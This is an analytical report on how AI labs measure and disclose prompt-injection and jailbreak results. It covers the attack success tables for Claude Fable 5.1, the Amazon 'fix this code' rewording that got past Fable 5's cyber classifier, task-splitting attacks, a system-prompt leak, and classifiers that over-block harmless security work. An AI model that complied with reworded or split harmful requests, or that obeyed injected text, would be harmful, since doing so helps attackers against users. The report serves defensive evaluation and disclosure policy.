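Anthropic could truthfully have advertised an attack success rate of 0%, 0.1% or 57% for Claude Fable 5.1, its flagship model from September until November, based on the figures in its *System Card* (2026). The table sets out the tests. The safeguards are mainly probes that inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In the browser test, they also include auto mode's check on each action.

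| Test | Attacks | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt, safeguards off | Success per attempt, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan contest archive | Fixed | 1 | 0.1% | Not given | Not given |
| Browser | Written against Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 / 0 of 110 |
| Computer use | Automated attacker | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 / 2 of 14 |
| Coding | Older automated attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 / 18 of 40 |
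| Coding | Newer automated attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 / 36 of 40 |

In the last row, the probes cut the success rate per attempt by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The probes therefore protect a programmer whose agent reads one hostile file much better than they protect a company that someone attacks 200 times.

VentureBeat sensibly advises buyers to ask for the rate on the surface they will use, such as a browser or a coding tool, but the rate also depends on the type of attack. Fable 5.1's weakest surface against the contest attacks was computer use, at 4.1% after 15 attempts compared with 0.3% for coding, but against the automated attackers it was coding, by a wide margin.

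Anthropic thinks the coding tests strongly favour the attacker. Gray Swan trained its attacker on the same 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models, before running it on the new models. A real attacker can't practise on the victim's exact task, so 57% is too high as a forecast. But anyone can subscribe to a coding agent and practise on similar tasks, so the realistic figure is probably well above the 0.3% from the contest archive.

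The 0% in a browser has the opposite weakness, because the red-teamers wrote those attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, and didn't revise them to get past auto mode. A similar zero for Opus 5 prompted The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Anthropic's September tests, attacks carried over from the same older model worked on Opus 5 in 7 of 110 scenarios with the safeguards off. That result matters to companies that build their own browser agents because, as VentureBeat points out, they get the model through Anthropic's developer interface, without the product's safeguards.

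The computer-use result shows progress. In February, VentureBeat reported that attackers using 200 attempts had broken Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of computer-use scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, while Fable 5.1 failed in 2. Each scenario changes the rate by about seven percentage points, so a lab should publish the count along with the percentage.

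### When a different model answers

In all these tests, Anthropic left on the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests. Against the newer coding attacker, the cybersecurity classifier diverted about 64% of the requests to the older Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against that model. This implies that nearly nine in ten of the attacks Opus 4.8 received succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded.

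A safeguard against misuse may therefore have made the product easier to hijack. The results don't quite prove this, because the classifier didn't choose at random which requests to send to Opus 4.8. It probably sent the attacks that looked most like hacking, and some of those might have fooled Fable 5.1 too. Running the same attacks with the classifier off would settle the question, but only Anthropic can do that, because it now requires outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on.

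The browser results show the same pattern. Opus 4.8 handled about 11% of the 1,100 attempts but 20 of the 29 attacks that succeeded, a failure rate of roughly 17%, compared with just under 1% for Fable 5.1. On the contest archive, the switch made no difference. One attack in 1,653 succeeded when an older model answered, and four in 5,471 when Fable 5.1 did. A lab that ran only the archive's fixed attacks would have concluded that falling back to a weaker model was harmless.

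Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. In the meantime, it could give the older model fewer permissions, so that an agent can't run commands or send files after switching from the stronger model. The switch matters less in a chat, where a hijacked answer can do less damage.

### Comparing the labs

The figures below are among the most informative each developer has published on indirect injection. Google's come from the agent-swarm research, not a model card.

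| Developer and system | Setting | Attempts | Attacks adapted? | Injection safeguards | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Coding | 200 per scenario | Trained on the scenarios with earlier models | Off / on | 56.87% / 12.80% of attempts |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Text from tools | Averaged over all queries | Yes | Off | 0.21% of attempts |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Unrelated tool calls | Up to 320 per scenario | Yes | Off | 34% of scenarios |
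| Meta, LlamaFirewall | AgentDojo | No figures for repeated attempts | No | Off / on | 17.6% / 1.75% |

Fable 5.1 did better than Astra on Gray Swan's contest attacks, the nearest thing to a common test, although its rate in the table looks 270 times as bad. After 15 attempts, attackers had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and an 8.5% chance against Astra, on two collections of almost the same size. Anthropic reports 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and between 24% and 53% for most other developers' models. These results are better evidence than the table, but the models still weren't tested under the same conditions. The Claude models had their blocking classifiers on, and the others had whatever protections their public versions included.

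Even this shared test changes over time. Opus 5 scored 2.0% after 15 attempts when Anthropic launched it and 4.8% in the September card, but Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the test in between. Someone comparing the two cards would think the model had become worse.

Anthropic also stops at 15 attempts here, though it went further for Opus 4.5. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate against that model rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Fable 5.1 failed in 5 of 7,124 runs. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 7% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, if attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard.

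OpenAI's averages can hide a model that is getting worse. The GPT-5.6 version of Luna had an indirect failure rate of 2.94%, the best of that family, according to TechRepublic, while GPT-6 Luna's rate was 4.20%. If OpenAI kept the test the same, Luna's failure rate rose by about 40% while Sol improved. Another OpenAI score is hard to interpret without more history. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on connector attacks, down from 0.998 for its predecessor, yet the later GPT-5.6 card says GPT-5.5 resisted practically every attack on a test of the same kind. Customers need to know whether OpenAI changed the model, the attacks or the scoring.

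Google DeepMind puts full safety results in separate reports and summarises them in model cards. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, with some exploratory work on misalignment, but not prompt injection. In a separate post, Google lists its defences for Gemini, including classifiers, link removal and user confirmation, but doesn't say how often attacks get past them. Yet Google's researchers have published some of the most demanding injection tests of any lab. Adding those results to the model card, along with a second set for the product with its defences in place, would take Google little effort.

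Based on Meta's figures, its two guardrails together appear to stop about 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. But the attacks tested were AgentDojo's fixed ones, so the result is weak evidence of how well the guardrails would stop an attacker who knows they are there.

### What counts as a jailbreak

OpenAI and Anthropic report jailbreaks in even less comparable ways. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures leave out OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring. OpenAI also treats accounts it considers higher risk more conservatively, so two people may get different answers to the same request. A report should state which kind of account the testers used.

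Anthropic gives more detail about outside tests of the complete product. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws, and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. The company 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker extracted useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

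Trajectory Labs' testers reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed them and classed one as permitted work on repairing a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into harmless-looking requests, such as a fix or a small utility, without telling the model the goal. Four of those sessions ended in a working attack after a weaker model supplied the missing parts. One can therefore count zero successful attacks by Fable 5.1 alone, or four with its help.

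Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well unaided. That may be true, since the flaws were public and one was the famous Log4Shell bug of 2021. Anthropic could test this expectation by giving the same testers the same amount of time with only the weaker model. If the testers failed, the four sessions would count as real assistance. In those sessions, people used the splitting attack that Glukhov and colleagues had described in theory against a current product.

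Much of Fable 5.1's protection clearly comes from its classifiers. Without them, the model refused 90.3% of openly malicious requests in Claude Code, so nearly one in ten got through. Anthropic summed up the evidence for Fable 5.1's predecessor by calling its cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. A customer can't do much with that phrase unless it comes with the hours, testers and counts.

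### Reporting a flaw from outside

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Ordinary bounties suit flaws that an engineer can reproduce and repair, but a jailbreak may work one time in five, have many variants, and need a new round of training to fix. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its general bounty for reasons like these when it opened the program in 2023.

Labs have since paid for jailbreaks mainly through separate programmes with narrow targets. OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty for GPT-5 offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten test questions, and admitted only vetted applicants who agreed to keep their findings confidential. Anthropic's paid programmes have also focused on universal jailbreaks for weapons-related subjects. These rules direct effort at the most serious harm, but they leave little reward for finding a quick way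 round refusals on other subjects, where testers have found some models far easier to break.

Prompt injections fit the ordinary model of flaw reporting better than jailbreaks do because they have a victim and a visible consequence. Google's AI reward programme, which opened in October 2025, pays for reports of attacks that make a product take a harmful action or leak private data. Google directs people with jailbreaks to the product's feedback form instead. VentureBeat's comparison lists a one-week live injection contest at Anthropic, only a biology bounty at OpenAI, and no bounty at Google or Meta. VentureBeat presumably counted only contests tied to a particular model, which would explain why it left out Google's standing programme.

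Paying for reports according to the harm a flaw can cause is a good rule, and it should cover design choices as well as coding mistakes. PromptArmor, for example, stole files through Copilot Cowork by exploiting the way Microsoft had designed the agent. Labs should accept such reports even when the product "works as intended", because otherwise they will learn about the theft from someone else.

Many software flaws also receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a shared public catalogue. Security teams use the number to check whether they have an affected version and whether a fix exists. Authorised organisations issue the numbers, and large vendors often issue them for their own products. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives three examples that involve prompt injection. EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, is CVE-2025-32711. The other two,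 from May 2026, are in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. The way the toolkit connected the model's output to tools could let an injection run unauthorised code.

The Semantic Kernel flaws fit naturally in the catalogue, since developers had to update their own copies. The case for including EchoLeak is less obvious, because Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. Vendors used to leave such flaws out, but Microsoft said in 2024 that it would issue catalogue numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers needn't act. That is the better practice for agents, because a company whose assistant was exposed for four months may want to search its logs even after the flaw is fixed.

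Jailbreaks generally get no CVE number, and neither does a model's general tendency to obey planted text. Neither problem can be traced to a faulty line of code, and a new version of the model may reduce it without removing it. Listing every successful prompt would also overwhelm the CVE catalogue. A lab can still track these flaws by giving each serious technique its own identifier and listing the affected models, the date it changed the safeguards, and the technique's success rate before and after the change.

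### Protection for testers

Someone who tests a lab's product without permission risks a lawsuit and the loss of their account. Terms of service usually forbid bypassing safeguards, and in the United States the tester may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main anti-hacking law. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it wouldn't prosecute good-faith security research under that law. But its policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether "security research" includes showing that a chatbot will explain how to make a poison.

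A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish research that follows stated rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds in 2024. A legal safe harbour rules out lawsuits, and a technical one protects good-faith researchers from losing their accounts. Technical protection matters more for jailbreaks than for ordinary bugs, because testing for jailbreaks looks like abuse. Banning people after repeated blocked requests is a reasonable defence against criminals, but it will catch honest testers first because they don't try to hide.

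A criminal can claim to be a researcher. Labs can address this by registering testers in advance, limiting the most dangerous subjects to vetted people, and letting someone outside the enforcement team hear appeals. But a lab that controls registration could refuse its critics or choose only friendly testers. An independent body could approve testers instead, which would make both harder.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, extended these ideas to how people report flaws. They proposed standard report forms with rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and shared channels for passing a report to every developer it affects. Shared channels would help because a technique that works on one company's model often works on others, but someone who reports it through an ordinary bounty has no easy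 way to tell the other companies, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid it.

### When to publish the details

People who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly report it privately and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The deadline gives the vendor time to fix the flaw and a reason to do so. Earlier cases support both the waiting period and the publication. Anthropic carried a weakness it had known about for three months into Claude Cowork, and PromptArmor, by publishing it, at least told users what they were exposed to. Cline ignored a private report, and eight days after Adnan Khan published the weakness, someone released the unauthorised version of its tool.

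Cline's users would have been safer if the company had answered Khan, but it is harder to judge whether Khan was right to publish. Publishing made the weakness easier to find, but if Khan had stayed silent, users would have remained exposed to anyone else who noticed it in the public project. Someone whose report goes unanswered can first publish the affected product, the possible damage and a setting that prevents it, then release the details later. This works well for permissions, where advice to turn off command access protects users without teaching the attack, but less well where the warning itself reveals the attack.

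The case for delaying publication is stronger when the weakness lies in the models themselves. A lab can update a classifier in days, but retraining a model takes longer, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. In July 2026, the jailbreaker known as Pliny said he had a technique that worked on all major models and was withholding it. If he was right, publishing it would have let attackers target every product at once, and no single company could have fixed them all.

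Outsiders haven't seen the technique, so they can't check his claim. His November leak is better documented. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) reported that he extracted Claude Code's instructions soon after Fable 5.2's release and posted them online. They ran to 953,659 characters, about 30 times the length of the version Anthropic had published. The leak shows that he can quickly extract confidential text from a new product, but it doesn't confirm the July claim, because making a model reveal its instructions is much easier than making it help with a weapon.

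Withholding an attack technique protects the public only while nobody else finds it, and labs can't defend against it unless the finder tells them. A responsible finder would give it privately to all the affected developers, through the kind of shared channel Longpre and colleagues proposed, and publish only that it exists, which models were tested and the success rate. An independent tester could confirm these results without releasing the method.

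Secrecy achieves little when attackers can break it within hours, as the leaked instructions show. According to 凤凰网, the instructions describe 128 tools and some strict limits, such as a default block on the command that deletes files. Attackers may find the list of tools useful, but customers need to know the limits to set sensible permissions. Anthropic could publish those limits itself and design the product assuming that attackers will read the rest.

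### A minimum disclosure

Besides the attacker, budget and definition of success, a lab should state which model answered, which version of the safeguards was running, and whether API customers get the same protection. Saying only that safeguards were on is too vague, because attack success rates can differ widely between versions. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 4.5 in a browser succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with the improved ones.

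The lab should also list the failures it knows remain. Anthropic says all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in a browser were in low-severity scenarios. It would be more useful to say what the attacks made the model do, because a false calendar entry may be trivial for one customer and serious for another. The lab can do this without revealing the wording of any attack. The list should include reported weaknesses that the lab has decided not to fix, with its reasons and any setting that reduces the risk.

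Labs should keep updating system cards as the product changes after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log, and OpenAI added GPT-Red's results to the GPT-5.6 card in August, after the model's launch. Anthropic used the Fable 5.1 card to correct an error in earlier cards, where Gray Swan had labelled some runs "without thinking" although the models had been reasoning. Labs should also add each correction to the card that contained the mistake, since customers who still use the older model will look there. When a lab changes a safeguard, it should rerun a fixed set of tests and report the old and new rates together, including the effect on harmless requests.

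A lab's average fix time can be misleading if it leaves out unresolved reports. If a lab fixes nine of ten serious reports within a week and leaves the tenth open for 200 days, its average for closed reports is still at most a week. The lab should therefore also publish the number of open reports, the age of the oldest, and the typical times to a first reply, a temporary protection and a tested repair. It should count time from the first report of the underlying problem. Otherwise, delays can be left out when a lab closes a new report as a duplicate. Anthropic did this with Manifold's forged-click flaw, and the 54 days that followed would be missing from figures calculated that way.

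## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

How quickly a lab should fix a reported flaw depends on its severity, but in June 2026 there was no agreed way to judge the severity of a jailbreak. That month, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a single jailbreak, and Anthropic's strongest public model went offline for nearly three weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, with classifiers that blocked many probably harmless cybersecurity requests as well as dangerous ones. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal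 jailbreak. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate any jailbreaks.

### Three days in June

On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave administration officials a report by its researchers describing a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. President Trump approved the decision to cut off access, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

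Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

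The controls barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a noncitizen as an export, as Fortune (2026) explains. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises other AI companies to consider whether they need such checks.

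### What Amazon's researchers found

Most public information about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic isn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Moussouris describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case Fable produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

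Whether this was a serious failure depends partly on what the classifiers were supposed to block. In July, Anthropic published its four categories of cybersecurity use in detail:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
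| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

When an answer to the benign-looking request "Fix this code" repairs an unknown flaw, it also reveals where the flaw is. That counts as low-risk if other models could have found the flaw and high-risk if they couldn't. A script that tests the repair may work by attacking the unrepaired version, which comes close to writing an exploit. One innocent request can therefore lead to answers in three of the four categories, and a classifier can't always tell them apart without knowing what other models can find.

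Anthropic considers the finding minor because weaker models could do the same things. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Moussouris goes further and says there was no bypass, since defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

Her description of the work is convincing, but her conclusion isn't. Fable refused a direct request, then gave much the same help when the researchers reworded it. Anthropic calls this a bypass, though only of the safety margin. That may understate the problem, because Anthropic's own table puts exploit-writing in the high-risk category. The better reason for calling the finding minor is that an attacker gained nothing they couldn't have got from Haiku.

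That comparison shows that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but not that the technique works only on easy flaws. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes trying the same prompts on code with a flaw that Mythos can find but weaker models miss. If Fable had found such a flaw, the government would have had a much stronger case.

### The government's reasons

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a senior official's claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Six companies finding this would be far better evidence than one report. But Axios says only that the other companies called officials, and neither outlet describes any test that those five carried out.

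Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. The government had told the company that this release would be the first test case for the executive order on AI the President had signed a week earlier, and officials felt Anthropic then dismissed their concerns. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details of what was wrong.

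The government's best argument was about the model behind the filters. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that releases at that level should go through the administration so it could make sure its own security systems were ready. Officials also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Fable's safeguards were all that kept the public from Mythos's abilities, and someone had found a gap in them within days. On this view, it hardly matters that Haiku could write the same demonstration. Officials who didn't know how far the gap extended had a reasonable case for a short pause.

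The way the government imposed the controls is harder to defend. It didn't identify the problem in the letter, so Anthropic couldn't start by fixing it. The controls also took Mythos away from vetted defenders, who didn't need a jailbreak. And if the government's real concern was the underlying model, it could have raised that before June 9. A source close to Anthropic says the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

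Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter. The signatories know what defenders need from AI, but Moussouris wrote that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report. So the letter is good evidence about the harm the controls do to defenders, but much weaker evidence about the jailbreak.

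### The demand for zero bypasses

In the talks that followed, the government wanted assurance that nobody would use the model to harm US citizens, according to a Reuters report cited in eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*. Taken literally, that assurance would require zero bypasses, since a single serious bypass could cause such harm.

No lab can promise to stop every jailbreak. Anthropic said on June 12 that perfect resistance was probably beyond every provider, and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. UK AISI's work on earlier models supports this, because by December 2025 its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also cites a proof, published the same month by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite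 set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Like the impossibility results of 2023, the proof doesn't establish how hard a bypass is to find or how much damage it can do, both of which a regulator needs to know.

Anthropic argued that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to the whole industry. That is true of a rule covering every model, but officials had said they were worried only about models at Mythos's level. A rule limited to those models would have applied only to Anthropic in June. It would apply to other labs as they caught up, which Moussouris expected many to do within months.

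Security researchers, however, feared that a lab expecting punishment for any bypass would have a strong reason to block everything borderline, including much of what defenders use. Moussouris said that no fix for the behaviour in Amazon's report would leave the model as useful to defenders. Senator Mark Warner, who thinks some export restrictions on AI may be justified, criticised the process and asked Congress for clear rules on testing and approving frontier models. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

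### The terms of the return

The government eventually accepted a weaker standard than zero bypasses. On June 26 it first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organisations the government had approved. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet agreed by June 27 that Fable was safe to return, though other agencies had. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

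Anthropic had trained a new classifier in the meantime. It says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers one known technique, so, like a test with fixed attacks, it doesn't show how the classifier would perform against someone who keeps rewording the request. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic doesn't say that CAISI checked the 99% figure, though Resilient Cyber treats CAISI's agreement as independent confirmation of it.

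The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how much more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could also find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. For the cases in Amazon's report, the fix mostly changes which Claude model answers. It adds real protection only if the technique could also have unlocked abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, which nobody has publicly tested.

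Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

This one case shows that a lab can train and deploy a targeted fix in under three weeks, and that the fix leaves honest users worse off. It can't show whether the withdrawal prevented an attack. It also can't show how the government would treat another lab, because this administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. The defense secretary had earlier labelled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of Claude, and Warner openly questioned whether security was the real motive. FAR.AI failed to break Fable 5 in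 a test it published on July 29, four weeks after the model's return, but that result is weak evidence about the version Amazon tested.

### A draft scale for severity

Anthropic responded to the dispute by drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | High score |
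|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
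| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret held by a trusted reporter | Already public |

The four scores add up to one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, but has not set an exact multiple. If the multiple were five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

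If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise if, for example, the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, has no quick fix, or becomes more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used logging tool. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell that month, when Anthropic assumes nothing else could, the capability gain would have been high. A jailbreak that worked only on that flaw would score zero for breadth, but reviewers could still raise the level because so much software was at risk. If the same jailbreak led a model to find Log4Shell today, the capability gain would be zero and the level would drop to CJS-0, because every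 scanner now detects the flaw.

By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding is CJS-0 if Anthropic has the facts right. If the senior official was right and the technique gave access to the full abilities of Mythos, it would score high on capability gain and breadth, and also on discoverability once Moussouris had published the three words. The two sides couldn't have used the scale to settle who was right, but by applying it they would have seen that nearly everything depended on whether the technique gave access to those abilities, which a few days of testing could probably have established.

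### Where the scale is weak

The rule against lowering a level protects less than it seems to, because a developer that grades its own model also chooses the four scores. If it scores capability gain at zero, it has no need to lower the result. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that labs listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee to act. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release. In June, Anthropic chose both the models to compare with Fable and the outside expert. Anthropic's conclusion may well be correct, but a government that already distrusted the company had little reason to accept it. An independent body such as CAISI could run the comparison instead and publish which models it used.

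The baseline also moves, as the Log4Shell example shows. A moving baseline makes sense when a lab is deciding what to fix first, since blocking something that every scanner does achieves little. But it also lets one lab's weak safeguards lower the scores of jailbreaks found in another lab's models. Anyone can break two of the rival models in FAR.AI's test for under $300. If models like these count as existing tools, a jailbreak of Fable that gives the same help scores zero, and no lab has to take responsibility for the problem. Scores can also become too low over time, because a technique that gains an attacker nothing on one model may gain a great deal on a stronger successor. A lab would therefore have to rescore old jailbreaks at each release and record the date and baseline each time.

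The scale also handles small bypasses poorly because it grades one technique at a time. If an attack needs five steps and an attacker has a separate narrow trick for each, every trick might score low, or even zero, although together they complete the attack. Testers later split tasks in much this way against Fable 5.1. Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise a level when jailbreaks combine, but it doesn't make clear whether they can still do so after scoring has stopped at zero. Checking combinations by hand would also be slow, since 40 open reports make 780 pairs, before counting groups of three. Testers could instead try to complete whole attacks using any of the reported techniques.

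Resilient Cyber raises another objection, drawn from the history of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does, and the US government recently stopped using these scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. Anthropic's scale similarly doesn't account for what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same technique is a much bigger problem in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. A lab can't know every customer's setup, but it knows its own products and could rate a jailbreak separately for each one.

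### Since July

In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own jailbreak rating, modelled on CVSS (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, 2026). Its criteria are capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. A shared rating would make it harder for one lab to invent a lenient scale. But the Forum's members are AI developers, so they would still be setting the criteria used to grade their own models.

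OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, is developing a rival called AIVSS. The founding members of AIVSS include people from NIST, the National Security Agency, the bank JP Morgan and several technology companies, including Anthropic and Google. Resilient Cyber, whose author is also a founding member, describes OWASP as the most natural home for a jailbreak scale. Because AIVSS starts with the risks of agents, it may better account for what a jailbroken model can access.

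## Standards for calling a mitigation adequate

A severity score describes a single jailbreak, but before releasing a model, a lab has to judge whether its safeguards as a whole are good enough. People in the field use at least five different standards to make that judgment.

### Five standards and who uses them

The simplest standard is that nobody knows of a bypass. The US government came close to demanding this in June, and labs rely on a milder version when they report that testers found no universal jailbreak. But a lab can pass by not looking very hard, since a safeguard meets the standard whether it survives 100 hours of testing or 10,000.

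Under an economic standard, a mitigation is adequate if bypassing it takes more time or money than the bypass is worth to the attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that takes more time to jailbreak than its answers would save, so most attackers would have no reason to bother. FAR.AI's estimates of the dollar cost of a jailbreak suit this standard well.

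In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers no capability gain over tools they already had. This standard depends on which tools count, and Anthropic counted other companies' models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's AI safety law, disregards the risk from information that the public can get "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model like those behind chatbots, so a lab can't use this exclusion merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This makes the law the better baseline for a public rule.

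A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes the idea from a British defence standard and describes two kinds. An inability case is meant to show that the model lacks the dangerous capability. A control case is meant to show that safeguards keep the risk tolerably low even if the model has that capability, which still requires someone to decide how much risk is tolerable.

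The last standard is whether the lab will notice and repair safeguards before much harm is done, on the assumption that they will sometimes fail after release. Labs already use this as part of their case that their safeguards are adequate. For example, Anthropic assessed its rapid response to new jailbreaks in its 2025 report on its weapons safeguards.

### How a safety case works

Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers from Redwood Research and UK AISI, combine several of these standards. They imagine an assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

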